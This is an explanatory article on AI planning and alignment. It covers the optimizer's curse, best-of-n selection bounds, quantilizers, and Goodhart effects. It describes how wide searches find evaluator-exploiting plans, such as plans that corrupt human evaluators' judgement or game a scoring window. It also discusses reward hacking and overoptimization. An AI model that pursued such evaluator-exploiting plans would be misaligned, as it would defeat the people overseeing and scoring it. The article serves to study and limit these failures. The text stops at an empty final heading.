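# Learned proposals and narrow search as limits on how hard AI planners optimize

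## What is the argument that planners choose among a few human-like plans?

An AI planner is a system that works out a course of action before it acts. Many planners have one part that proposes plans and another that scores them, and they carry out the plan with the highest score. People plan this way too, at least sometimes. The scores are only estimates, so a plan can score highest because it is good or because the scoring overrates it. The more plans a planner scores, the more likely it is that a badly overrated one wins. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, disagree about how much this matters. One argument is that it matters less than it seems because real planners consider only a few plans, all similar to those a person would come up with.

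A woman whose household spends $400 a month more than it earns might think of three ways to fix the budget: cut restaurant meals and subscriptions, rent out the spare room, or refinance the car loan. She estimates how much each would save or bring in over the next twelve months, subtracts something for the inconvenience, and chooses to rent out the room. The *proposer* is whatever in her memory and habits produced the three ideas. The *evaluator* is the process she used to estimate their value. The *search breadth*, or n, is the number of candidates she scored, here three.

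Other ideas could have occurred to the woman with the budget. Selling the car had a fair chance of coming to mind, robbing a bank had a tiny one, and a particular forty-step sequence of currency trades had practically none. The *proposal distribution* is the set of these chances for every possible plan, before any scoring. Its *anchoring* is how closely it stays to the plans humans would produce. The woman's proposals are anchored because she is human, but an AI system's anchoring depends on how its developers trained it.

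### What goes wrong when a planner searches everything

Her figure for the spare room is probably too high. She may have forgotten the heating bill, or the tax on the rent. She could equally have made a mistake in the other direction, but then she would have been less likely to choose the room, so the choice itself favours estimates that err upward. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect its usual name and showed that it needs no bias in the estimates. If a decision maker takes unbiased estimates at face value and picks the highest, the chosen option will on average turn out to be worth less than its estimate. (The name does seem to start with them. That is also the conclusion of a post on a statistics blog, *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), whose author had co-written an overlapping analysis that appeared a year after theirs.)

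A plan's score is S = V + E, where V is the plan's true value and E is the evaluator's error. Choosing the plan with the largest S favours a large E just as much as a large V. In an example from Smith and Winkler, reproduced on the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all truly worth zero, and each estimate is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision maker expects 0.85 on average and gets zero, even though each estimate is unbiased.

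This disappointment is harmless, since the other two options were also worth zero. It is also larger than it would ordinarily be. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to that paper replaced some faulty simulation results but kept the pattern they had reported: the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. This makes sense, because when one option is far better than the rest, errors seldom change which one is chosen.

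Discounting high estimates is a remedy for the ordinary case too. Suppose true values are normally distributed around a known average m with variance τ², and errors have variance σ². The best guess at the value of a plan with estimate S is then m + (S − m) · τ²/(τ² + σ²). If money-saving ideas bring in $150 a month on average, the estimate for the spare room is $350, and the two variances are equal, she should expect about $250. Smith and Winkler called this correction disciplined skepticism.

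For a list of three, the curse is a nuisance. The serious worry is a planner that picks the highest-scoring plan out of *all possible plans*. A planner with ten options at each of a hundred steps has 10^100 plans to choose from. In a set that large, the evaluator's errors are no longer like modest random noise, because some plans manipulate the evaluator or exploit the gap between what it measures and what anyone wanted. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, gave several examples with Garrett Baker in 2022. In one, the evaluator is a group of people who deliberate for 5,000 years about how many diamonds a plan would produce and then write down a number. Some possible sequence of actions would presumably damage their judgement partway through and lead them to write down an enormous number. In another, the evaluator counts the diamonds that exist a hundred years from now, and the winning plan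 makes diamonds exist briefly around that date.

In the household example, the woman's tally runs for twelve months, so the best score over all possible plans might go to a very large loan whose first repayment falls due in month thirteen. A plan that scores high because the evaluator is wrong about it is an *evaluator-exploiting plan*. Choosing one is no longer harmless, since the loan is really worth far less to her than giving up restaurant meals would have been. Discounting helps much less here, because the formula above relies on a correct average and correct variances. As Turner and Baker pointed out, a search through all possible plans will also find the places where those are wrong.

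These arguments don't prove that the top-scoring plan is always bad. For example, a planner can't exploit an evaluator that gives one specific, harmless plan a score of 1 and every other plan a score of 0. When readers pointed this out, Turner agreed and narrowed his claim to the cases people care about, in which the planner is supposed to find a plan that its designers could not have written down themselves. He thought that nobody knows how to build an evaluator for those cases that can't be exploited by a search over all plans. There is no proof of this, though the examples make it easy to believe.

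### Where the reply came from

Much of the reply also came from Turner. He criticized proposals to train one system, an actor, to produce whatever plans another system, a grader, rates most highly. An actor with that goal can gain from every mistake the grader makes. In an essay later in 2022, he argued that this is a strange way to build a mind and that planning does not require it.

Turner used the term *grader-optimization* for aiming at the plan that one's own evaluator would rate highest, and held that considering a few plans and picking the best doesn't count. For example, one man might think of five things to do with his brother today and pick whichever sounds the most fun. Another might have a single aim in life, to find and carry out the plan that he himself would rate as the most fun. Both propose plans, evaluate them and act on the highest-rated one they have found. But the first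 man uses his ratings to choose a pleasant day, and he stops once he has a good enough idea. The second has a reason to study how his ratings work and look for odd inputs that raise them, whether or not any fun results.

Turner also concluded that a planner considering every possible plan must make its evaluator robust to the worst possible inputs while generating those inputs itself. He thought it far wiser to rule out large parts of the search space and to make separate decisions about what to think about next and for how long. His example was choosing among three research directions for the coming month. If he is grumpy while thinking about the second, he may wrongly reject it even if it is the best. He does not expect such a mistake to be fatal, because he ordinarily considers plans whose value he overestimates by fairly small amounts.

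To show that such a planner could exist, Turner sketched one in code. It starts from a plan to do nothing. It draws five possible modifications from a learned model, accepts one if it raises the predicted number of diamonds, and repeats until the model offers no further improvement. At no point does the program rank all plans, or even hold more than a handful at once. (Five at a time is not the same as five in total, though. A loop like this can run for many rounds, and each round selects by score again.)

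Turner's distinction concerns what the search is for and does not limit n, the number of candidates scored. A planner with innocent motives that scored a trillion candidates and took the top one could choose a plan that exploits its evaluator without having looked for one. Turner answered that a planner able to reflect on its own thinking would avoid such searches, but that is a prediction about what the planner would prefer. A more mundane reason to expect short lists is that longer ones take more compute to generate and score.

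John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) proposed aligning an AI by locating the search process inside its network and pointing that process at a new goal. In a comment on it that year, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted that search would play such a large part in the systems people end up building, because it is inefficient compared with learned rules of thumb. A model that can perform 10^15 operations cannot consider 10^100 plans, but he thought it could well compare 10, or even 10^6.

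With 10^15 operations, a planner that spent one operation on each plan would cover only one in every 10^85 possible plans, and one operation is too few to judge a plan. If the planner considers only a million plans, it can spend a billion operations on each. If it considers ten, it can spend 10^14 on each, which might be enough to evaluate them carefully.

Wentworth objected that Shah seemed to equate search with guessing and checking, though many search algorithms do better than that. A* search, a standard method for finding routes, uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide which paths to extend. The estimate can come from a simplified version of the problem. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit. Shah replied that he had meant to include such methods. He added that their estimates are very specific to the setting and the goal,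 which Wentworth disputed.

Although their dispute was about retargeting, Wentworth's point also applies here. Listing every plan would take too much computation, but a planner might still find a top-scoring plan by a cleverer method that scores few complete plans along the way. So a low n limits selection only to the extent that the evaluator's scores did not already guide which plans got onto the list.

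### The argument in five premises

Put together, these pieces give an argument that runs as follows.

1. The planner compares few candidates before it chooses.
2. The candidates come from a learned distribution: training or experience has taught the proposer which plans tend to suit which situations, and the planner does not work through the space of possible plans.
3. That distribution is human-like, in that it gives most of its probability to plans a person might produce.
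4. Evaluator-exploiting plans are rare in that distribution.
5. Further development of AI will not undo any of the above.

The conclusion is that such a planner will seldom choose a plan that exploits its evaluator, now or in the future. If so, the evaluator only has to be roughly right about the plans that are likely to come up. This matters because making an evaluator that is right about every possible plan looks hopeless.

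The argument needs both the claim about number and the claim about rarity (premises 1 and 4). Suppose one draw in a million from the proposer is an evaluator-exploiting plan, and the draws are independent. A list of ten then contains such a plan about once in 100,000 decisions. A list of a million, the larger of Shah's two figures, contains at least one about 63 percent of the time. Such a plan will tend to win once it is on the list, because a plan must score highly to count as evaluator-exploiting. Rarity therefore protects a planner with a short list but does very little for one with a long list. A short list also gives little protection if exploiting plans are common, as when a planner considers three proposals and one proposal in four exploits the evaluator.

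The human-likeness premise (3) serves mainly to make it believable that evaluator-exploiting plans are rare. People fixing a budget mostly think of things like spare rooms and car loans, not action sequences that would scramble their own judgement. Turner's account does not depend on this premise. In his account, the proposer reflects the planner's own history, which need not be human. For example, an animal-welfare activist and a businessman come up with different plans because they have cared about different things and so learned from different experiences. An AI system whose experience looked nothing like ours could satisfy the premise about learning but fail the one about human-likeness, and the argument's advocates would then need another reason to think evaluator-exploiting plans are rare. Unlike the other four premises, the premise about the future (5) is a forecast of what developers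 will build and what will sell.

Someone can accept all five premises and still expect trouble, partly because the planner's values may be wrong and considering only a few plans would not correct them. In an exchange with Turner, Shah imagined an overseer who mistakes pictures of diamonds for real ones and rewards a system for a plan that produced pictures. The system might come to favour pictures. It could then compare three sensible, human-like plans, judge each correctly by its own values, and carry out the best of them for making pictures of diamonds.

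The evaluator may also make mistakes. One reader gave Turner the example of a child who sincerely wants to work hard, reads some popular neuroscience, concludes that brain surgery would cure his distractibility, and asks a friend to operate. Turner agreed that this could happen and that the child would be overrating the plan. He claimed only that the child had not gone looking for the error. If the five premises hold, they rule out failures caused by searching too widely, but they don't prevent ordinary bad judgement.

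One objection to the argument is that the proposer may do the optimizing. Shah remarked in the same comment that what mostly matters is which plans the model generates. If training has already shaped the proposer to produce the kind of plan a wide search would have found, choosing among only three plans does not limit how hard the planner optimizes.

The other objection is that the limit will not last. A comment under the Alignment Forum post *Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities* argues that when a system has no existing behaviour to copy and cannot learn enough by practising against itself, it can make progress only by planning directly to maximise a learned estimate of reward.

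## How much optimization pressure does picking the best of n plans exert?

The simplest way to choose from a short list is *best-of-n*. The planner draws n candidates independently from its proposal distribution, scores each, and takes the one with the highest score. Developers use the same procedure with language models. The model generates several responses to a prompt, a second model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. Most of the mathematics of best-of-n comes from papers on language models, where responses correspond to plans.

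### The factor-n bound

Suppose that each time the woman with the budget comes up with an idea, there is a 5 percent chance that it is selling the car. If she comes up with three ideas independently, there is at most a 15 percent chance that selling the car is among them, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. (The exact figure is 14.3 percent.) She can only choose a plan that is on her list, so even if she would score selling the car above everything else, she will choose it at most 15 percent of the time.

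By the same reasoning, for any n, best-of-n makes a plan or group of plans at most n times as likely as the proposer made it. If each proposal has probability p of being a plan that exploits the evaluator, the planner chooses such a plan with probability at most np. This bound doesn't depend on the evaluator, so it holds even if every exploiting plan outscores every other plan. Applying it requires knowing how rare exploiting plans are among the proposals, but not what they look like or why the evaluator overrates them.

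Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derived the exact probabilities for the case where no two plans tie. For a given plan, let F be the probability that a single proposal scores no higher than it does, and let G be the probability that a proposal scores strictly lower. All n candidates score no higher with probability Fⁿ, and all of them score strictly lower with probability Gⁿ. Best-of-n therefore chooses the plan with probability Fⁿ − Gⁿ, while the proposer produces it with probability F − G. The ratio of the two, which Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, use to evaluate such planners from samples alone, is

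Fⁿ⁻¹ + Fⁿ⁻²G + … + Gⁿ⁻¹.

This sum has n terms, none greater than 1, so the ratio is at most n. Only plans near the very top of the ranking have a ratio close to n. For an improbable plan in the middle of the ranking, F and G are both about one half. With ten candidates, the ratio is then about 10 × (1/2)⁹, or 0.02, so selection makes that plan about fifty times rarer.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, reached the same limit by studying a softer rule, in which the planner picks among its n candidates at random but gives higher scorers better odds. Best-of-n is the extreme case in which the planner always picks the top scorer. Under the softer rule, the ratio equals n multiplied by a quantity that cannot exceed 1. They point out that this holds for any bounded score, including those from a badly mistaken evaluator.

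Suppose, as before, that one proposal in a million is an exploiting plan, and that such a plan would outscore everything else. The planner then chooses an exploiting plan whenever its list contains one, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With three candidates, that probability is 3 in a million, almost exactly the bound. With a million candidates, the bound is 100 percent but the true probability is the 63 percent given earlier, because some lists contain several exploiting plans and others contain none. Raising p to three in a million closes most of this gap. A proof in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses the fact that a response with probability 3/n appears among n draws more than 95 percent of the time, so a planner with a million candidates would nearly always choose an exploiting plan.

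These chances are per decision, so a system that made a million decisions a day, each among three plans, would still choose an exploiting plan about three times a day.

### Measuring the shift in nats

The bound describes the worst case for a single plan. Researchers measure how far selection shifts the planner's choices overall with the *KL divergence* between the distribution of chosen plans and the proposal distribution. Each plan has a ratio, which is the probability that the planner chooses it divided by the probability that the proposer produces it. The KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of this ratio, weighted by how likely the planner is to choose each plan. It is measured in nats and is zero for a planner that always acts on the first plan proposed.

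Since no ratio exceeds n, the KL divergence cannot exceed ln n. It is in fact lower, because the winner of a small contest is often some way below the top of the full ranking. To see how much lower, give every proposal a percentile between 0 and 1 according to its score. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere. All n draws land below v with probability vⁿ, so the highest of them has density n·vⁿ⁻¹. The average of ln(n·vⁿ⁻¹) under that density is

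ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which for three candidates is 1.10 − 0.67 = 0.43 nats.

Beirami and colleagues showed that this formula gives only an upper limit in general, although several earlier papers on language models had used it as the exact value. The true value can be far lower. In their simplest counterexample, the proposer has just two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Once the planner is almost sure to choose the better one, more draws change almost nothing. The KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whereas the formula gives 12.8 nats for a million draws.

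The formula is exact when no two plans tie and no single plan has a probability above zero, as with a continuous range of plans. It is nearly exact when the same plan seldom appears twice on one list: Beirami and colleagues proved that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the likeliest plan. If no plan has more than one chance in a thousand, a list of three puts the formula off by 0.012 nats at most. Long written plans usually satisfy the condition easily, since any exact wording is very improbable. Short answers may not. When the same group asked Google's Gemma 2 model for the capital of France, the formula was already well above the true value at around 20 draws. (*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also treats scores that are not one-to-one, which is more realistic.)

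For several list lengths, the table gives the formula's value, the winner's average score if scores are normally distributed, and the chance of choosing the one-in-a-million exploiting plan.

| Candidates scored (n) | KL divergence at most (nats) | Average winning score (standard deviations above the mean) | Chance of choosing the exploiting plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 3 in a million |
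| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 10 in a million |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 100 in a million |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 4.9 | 63 percent |

The 0.85 also appears in Smith and Winkler's example of three worthless options. Going from three candidates to a million adds only about four standard deviations to the winning score, but it makes choosing the exploiting plan about 200,000 times more likely. Much of the ordinary benefit of choosing comes from the first few candidates. Beirami and colleagues showed that the best of n proposals outscores a fresh one at most n/(n + 1) of the time, because each of n + 1 independent draws is equally likely to be the highest. The limit is 75 percent for three proposals and 91 percent for ten. Higher scores need not mean higher quality. In tests on grade-school math problems, Schweisthal and colleagues found that accuracy peaked and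 then fell as n grew, even though the winning score kept rising.

Because the KL divergence is an average, it can also level off and make further search look harmless just before a rare plan becomes the likely choice. Beirami and colleagues give a case with five possible outputs, in which the highest-scoring has a one in 10,000 chance of being drawn and the other four are equally likely. With 100 draws, the planner almost always settles on the second-best output, and the KL divergence is about 1.4 nats. The divergence barely changes for a while as the number of draws increases, but by 10,000 draws the rare output wins 63 percent of the time and the divergence has risen to about 5.7 nats.

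### Stopping at the first good-enough plan

Turner's man planning a day with his brother didn't quite use best-of-n, since he stopped once he had a good enough idea. Beirami and colleagues analysed this kind of rule too. Their planner keeps drawing until a plan's score reaches a fixed bar. If a fraction w of all proposals clears the bar, the planner draws 1/w plans on average, and every plan above the bar becomes 1/w times as likely as the proposer made it. The KL divergence is exactly ln(1/w). (A quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of a trusted distribution, shifts the probabilities in the same way.)

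The table gives 0.43 nats for a best-of-3 choice, which is the pressure a planner would exert by rejecting the worst 35 percent of its plans and taking the first plan it draws from the rest. A planner that accepts the first plan in the top quarter needs four draws on average and exerts 1.39 nats, about as much as choosing the best of ten. Choosing the best of ten needs ten draws but does slightly better, outscoring a fresh proposal 91 percent of the time, compared with 87.5 percent for the top-quarter rule.

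A planner that accepts the first plan to clear a threshold exerts little optimization pressure if the threshold is modest. If the threshold is so high that only the one-in-a-million exploiting plan clears it, the planner will go through a million proposals on average and always choose an exploiting plan. Picking the best of a million proposals avoids exploiting plans in the 37 percent of cases where none is proposed. The safety of stopping early therefore depends on how high the threshold is, unless something else, such as a limit on computing time, makes the planner give up.

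### Small choices at every step

Instead of scoring whole plans, the planner could choose one step at a time. In some text-generation systems, the language model produces a few possible continuations, a scorer picks one, and the model continues from there. Beirami and colleagues, who liken this method to a simple tree search, proved that the KL divergence for the whole text is at most the limit for one choice times the average number of choices.

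Picking the best of three options at each of 40 steps can therefore exert up to 40 × 0.432 = 17.3 nats of optimization pressure, although the planner scores only 120 options. A single choice among a million complete plans exerts less than this, and matching it would take a single choice among about 87 million. The increases in probability multiply across steps, so if each step can become three times as likely, a particular sequence of 40 steps can become 3⁴⁰ (roughly 10¹⁹) times as likely.

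The woman with the budget had practically no chance of thinking of the forty-step sequence of currency trades. Suppose that this sequence exploits her evaluator and requires one particular trade at each step, which her proposer suggests half the time. Without selection, she would produce the whole sequence about once in 1.1 trillion attempts. If she wrote out a million complete sequences and took the best, she would find it about once in a million such searches. If she instead chose each trade from three suggestions, and the required trade always scored highest, she would get each step right with probability 7/8. She would then get all forty right with probability (7/8)⁴⁰, or about once in 200 tries.

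Her chance has gone up about five-billion-fold, which is still far less than 3⁴⁰, because a trade that the proposer already suggests half the time cannot become three times as likely. The increase comes near 3⁴⁰ only if every required trade is rare among the proposals, and then the full sequence starts out so improbable that the increase may not matter. If each required trade came up one time in ten, for example, choosing step by step would raise the chance of the full sequence from 10⁻⁴⁰ to about 2 × 10⁻²³.

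The calculation also assumes that the evaluator scores the exploiting plan's next step highest at all forty points. If only the final trade raises the score, selection doesn't favor the sequence in the first thirty-nine choices, and it makes the whole sequence only 1.75 times as likely as it would be without selection. If a required trade scores below the alternatives, she makes it only when all three suggestions are that trade, which happens one time in eight, compared with one in two without selection. Choosing step by step therefore makes an exploiting plan less likely if its early steps score badly. The large loan with no repayments until month thirteen would do well, since it improves her twelve-month tally at once, but she would probably not get past the first few steps of a scheme that starts by spending her savings.

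How often exploiting plans have such obstacles on the way depends partly on how the evaluator scores unfinished plans. An evaluator that counts only what a plan has achieved so far will penalise the costly beginning, while one that forecasts the final score may not. For text generation, Beirami and colleagues report an argument that scores for partial responses are meaningful only if they reflect such a forecast. If the final score is mistaken, an accurate forecast of it will contain the same mistake from the earliest steps. More accurate forecasts would then bring the planner closer to the ceiling of 3⁴⁰.

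The 17.3 nats are easier to reach because at each step the evaluator only has to rank a large number of individually improbable options without ties, regardless of which options it ranks highest. Any shift away from the proposer's usual output counts toward the KL divergence, including a shift toward honest and useful plans.

### Proposals that build on high scorers

The proof of the factor-n bound requires every candidate to come from the same proposal distribution. A planner that keeps revising its best plan so far, such as Turner's diamond planner, doesn't meet that condition. After ten rounds of five modifications each, the diamond planner has scored fifty candidates, but a particular chain of ten changes could be up to 5¹⁰ (about ten million) times as likely as it would have been if the planner had accepted modifications without scoring them.

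The difference is larger when the result is compared with the planner's original proposals. Suppose a plan has forty yes-or-no details, each equally likely to go either way, and exactly one combination exploits the evaluator. An independent draw has about a one in 1.1 trillion chance of producing it. Suppose also that a plan's score rises with every detail that matches the exploiting combination. The planner starts with a random plan that has twenty details that don't match, changes one randomly chosen detail at a time, and keeps the change only if the score rises. It reaches the exploiting plan after about 144 tries on average. Under the bound, 144 independent draws would have at most about a one in eight billion chance of producing that plan.

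The proof is still valid, but the proposer has changed. Once the current plan is one detail away from the exploiting plan, each new candidate has a one in forty chance of being that plan, because the planner now proposes only close variants of the current one. A version of the bound still holds. The chance of ending up with an exploiting plan is at most the sum of each candidate's chance of exploiting the evaluator, given everything that came before it. Using this version requires knowing how the proposer behaves after it has seen a series of high-scoring plans, and its behaviour on a fresh problem may be a poor guide. The same problem arises when a language model rewrites its draft in response to a score.

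Evolutionary search exerts more optimization pressure because it combines plans. The planner scores a large batch, keeps the best few, and makes the next batch by mixing their parts and adding random changes. If an exploiting plan has two independent halves, each of which appears in one proposal in a thousand, the complete plan appears in one in a million. A batch of a thousand has about a 0.1 percent chance of containing the complete plan, but a 40 percent chance of containing both halves, possibly in different proposals. If each half scores high enough for the planner to keep it, one round of mixing can join them.

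This result depends heavily on the condition about the halves, as the earlier one did on the condition about the currency trades. When a plan gets no credit until every part is in place, keeping the high-scoring plans doesn't help find better ones, and revising or mixing plans does little better than blind sampling. The danger from these methods comes from evaluators whose errors can be exploited a little at a time. For example, if a report scores better for sounding confident, each draft can sound a bit more confident than the last.

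### Breaking the problem into subproblems

Another way around the limit came up in the exchange between Wentworth and Shah. Wentworth pointed out that a standard search technique is to split a problem into subproblems and search on each in turn, splitting them again where necessary. He thought a general search process would be useful to an AI system largely because the system could keep calling it on new subproblems as they arose. He thought people do something similar, and mentioned a colleague whose job had included finding housing for thirteen people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas.

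Solving the parts of a problem separately can vastly reduce how much a planner has to score. Take the planner with ten options at each of a hundred steps. If the steps don't affect one another, it can find the highest-scoring of all 10¹⁰⁰ plans by picking the best option at each step, which means scoring only 1,000 options. Shah's budget of 10¹⁵ operations would allow 10¹² for each one. In real problems, though, the steps are rarely so independent. The cheapest printer may be in a country with slow customs, so the choice of printer affects the choice of carrier. The more such dependencies there are, the less the planner gains by solving the parts separately, and the more it has to compare whole plans.

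Nested choices add up even when each list of options is short. Suppose that the colleague picks the best of three general approaches to shipping the books. The chosen approach leaves three subproblems, and the solution to each of those leaves three smaller ones. If he compares three options every time, he makes 13 choices and scores 39 options. A particular finished plan could become up to 3¹³, or about 1.6 million, times as likely as it would have been without selection. The average shift is much smaller, at most 5.6 nats, or about as much as picking the best of 750 complete plans. He wouldn't feel that he had searched widely, because he never considered more than three options at once.

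Subproblems also need their own scores. The colleague might judge carriers by price and printers by speed, and each score can be wrong in a different way. Whether the optimization pressure adds up in a single direction depends on whether doing well on the parts raises the score of the whole plan. A carrier that is cheapest because it loses every tenth parcel scores well on price, but the finished plan may then score badly and lose to another approach. Comparing finished plans would not correct an error that the scores for the parts share with the score for the whole.

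Shah granted that a trained system could plausibly work this way. He said recursion was the main thing he had not accounted for, and his point about the amount of computation required did not clearly apply to it. He still expected search to play only a minor role in real systems.

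## When does mild selection keep the evaluator's mistakes from deciding the outcome?

The damage from an evaluator's mistakes depends on how strongly the planner selects, which plans the evaluator misjudges, and how large those errors are.

### Choosing at random from the top tenth

Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer* in 2016. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes it as the first formal proposal for dealing with AI systems that score well on a stated goal while defeating its purpose. The designers start with a distribution of plans they trust, such as plans people have demonstrated. The quantilizer ranks these plans by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

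If the woman with the budget used q = 0.1, she would take all the ideas a sensible person might have, drop the lowest-scoring nine-tenths, and pick at random from the rest. With q = 1, she would do what a sensible person might do. As q approaches zero, she ends up with the highest-scoring idea a sensible person could have, however unusual.

As with accepting the first plan above a fixed bar, each surviving plan becomes at most 1/q times as likely as before. Let H be the harm that a plan does and that the evaluator fails to count, with H never below zero. Then

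expected H under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected H under the trusted distribution.

If sensible people's plans cause $2 of overlooked harm on average, a plan picked at random from the top tenth of them causes at most $20 on average. This limit holds even if nobody knows what the harms are or which plans cause them.

As Carey restates it, Taylor also proved that no other rule offers a better guarantee of this kind. An adversary who knew the planner's rule would attach the harm to the plans whose probability the rule raises most. A quantilizer raises the probability of nearly all its favoured plans by the same factor, so none of them is an especially good target. A planner that sometimes chooses a plan the trusted distribution never produces has no guarantee, because good results from the trusted distribution are no evidence about that plan.

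The weakness of the guarantee is that its limit on risk is a multiple of the risk already in the trusted distribution. If one trusted plan in a million is catastrophic, a planner using the top tenth (q = 0.1) picks a catastrophic plan at most once in 100,000 decisions. If one trusted plan in fifty is catastrophic, the limit rises to one decision in five, and at q = 0.02 the guarantee no longer limits the risk at all. Lowering q raises scores but loosens the limit in proportion.

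The case for quantilizing also depends on there being no known limit on how much worse a plan can be than its score. Carey showed that when such a limit is known, either taking the top-scoring plan or imitating people gives a better guarantee than any degree of quantilizing in between.

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated games where the stated score differed from the real goal. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to stay up and travel forward, but the stated score measured how far it leaned. In another, a pinball player could trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely. In all three games, agents trained to maximise the stated score did badly at the real task, and quantilizers did better.

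Quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. One with q = 0.01 clearly beat it at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games. Oddly, pinball was the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilizers there were neural networks trained on the best of 380 human games, and the top eighth is fewer than fifty games. The guarantee assumes exact sampling from the trusted distribution, which is hard for a network trained on so few examples.

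### How a short list can magnify a small error

Best-of-n has a similar guarantee. It makes no plan more than n times as likely as the proposer made it, so it multiplies the average of any quantity that is never negative by at most n. The square of the evaluator's error is such a quantity. With S for a plan's score and V for its true value,

average (S − V)² for the chosen plan ≤ n × average (S − V)² over proposals.

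Here, an evaluator's typical error means the square root of its average squared error. Selecting the best of n plans can raise the typical error by a factor of at most √n, and the average overestimate is never larger than the typical error. On a scale from 0 to 1, an evaluator with a typical error of 0.05 before selection therefore overestimates the best of four plans by at most 0.1 on average. For the best of 400, the limit is 1.0, which is useless as a guarantee because it spans the whole scale.

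How close a planner comes to these limits depends on where the errors fall. Imagine one evaluator that misjudges every plan by exactly 0.05, some up and some down. The plan it ranks first is always within 0.1 of the best plan on the list, even with a million candidates. A second evaluator is exactly right about 399 proposals in 400 and gives the remaining one, which is worthless, a perfect score of 1. Its typical error is also 0.05. If the true values of the other proposals range evenly from 0 to 1, best-of-n with the second evaluator gives these results:

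| Candidates scored (n) | Average score of the chosen plan | Average true value | Average overestimate | Limit on the overestimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.501 | 0.499 | 0.003 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.802 | 0.792 | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.955 | 0.906 | 0.049 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.992 | 0.771 | 0.221 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 0.999 | 0.367 | 0.633 | 1.00 |

As the number of candidates grows, the score of the chosen plan keeps rising, but its true value peaks at around twenty candidates and then falls. This decline in true value as the score rises is called *overoptimization*. With 400 candidates, the planner does worse than if it had acted on the first plan it generated.

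### When good plans are rare too

A short list also carries a risk, because it may contain no good plan. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* analyzes the tradeoff between the two risks in terms of *coverage*, which is how much probability the proposer gives to good plans. For each plan, the paper divides the probability that an ideal planner would produce it by the probability that the proposer would. C is the average of this ratio over plans drawn from the ideal planner, and a large C means poor coverage. If one proposal in a hundred is good, and the ideal planner produces only good plans, in the same relative proportions as the proposer, C is 100.

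Write ε for the evaluator's typical error. Once n is large enough for the list to be likely to contain a good plan, best-of-n falls short of the ideal planner by at most a constant times

C · log(1/ε)/n + √n · ε.

The first term shrinks as the list grows, because a good plan is more likely to be on it. The second grows, because a longer list also includes more plans that the evaluator misjudges. The best list length n grows roughly as (C/ε)^(2/3), so the list should be longer when the evaluator is better or the proposer is worse.

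No selection rule escapes the problem entirely. The paper proves that for any rule, with any amount of computation, there are cases where it falls short by at least ¼ · √C · ε. With C at 100 and a typical error of 0.05, that is 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1. (Best-of-n can do worse than this minimum. Making the evaluator a thousand times more accurate shrinks the minimum a thousandfold, but in the hardest cases it shrinks best-of-n's shortfall only about a hundredfold.)

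The rarity of exploiting plans helps only if good plans are much more common. Suppose one proposal in a thousand is good and one in a million exploits the evaluator. A list of 3,000 proposals contains a good plan 95 percent of the time and an exploiting plan only 0.3 percent of the time. If good plans are also one in a million, any list long enough to probably contain one is just as likely to contain an exploiting plan. If a proposer stays close to ordinary human ideas, its good plans could well be much more common than its exploiting plans for household budgets, but just as rare for problems that nobody has solved.

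### Small errors, large errors and their tails

Whether a long search helps depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. If errors follow a normal distribution, very large ones hardly ever occur. If true values are also normal, with the same variance, and are independent of the errors, then on average half of the winner's lead over the mean score is real, so more search keeps helping. On average, the highest-scoring of three plans has a true value 0.6 standard deviations above that of the average proposal, and the highest-scoring of a million is 3.4 above.

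If the evaluator's errors are heavy-tailed, however, lengthening the list of plans can eventually remove all the benefit of choosing. Suppose that doubling the size of an error makes it only eight times rarer, and that the evaluator overrates one plan in 1,000 by more than 5 standard deviations of true value. It then overrates one in 8,000 by more than 10. If true value is normally distributed, fewer than one plan in 10²² is really that good, so nearly every plan that scores above 10 does so because of an error. If errors are independent of true value, these plans are no better than average. As the list grows, the true value of the top-scoring plan therefore rises at first, then falls back toward the proposer's average.

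Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas analysed this contrast in two posts, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023). Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim for it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), written with Adrià Garriga-Alonso, extends the argument to language model training, where developers often train a model to raise its score while penalising KL divergence from the original model. If the errors in the score are heavy-tailed, this penalty does not reliably prevent the model from gaining score without gaining quality.

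This reasoning assumes that true values have light tails and are independent of the evaluator's errors. Research ideas, however, might have heavy-tailed values, with a few worth more than all the rest together. If the tail of the true values is heavier than that of the errors, the highest-scoring plans really are the best. Assuming independence is probably too favourable to the planner. The loan with no repayments until month thirteen scores high because it pushes its costs out of view, and those costs make it much worse than the average idea. When errors favour bad plans in this way, the winner's true value can fall below the proposer's average.

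A short list also helps when the evaluator's errors have heavy tails. In the example above, there is at most a 0.3 percent chance that the evaluator overrates the highest-scoring of three plans by more than 5 standard deviations.

### What happened to quality in experiments

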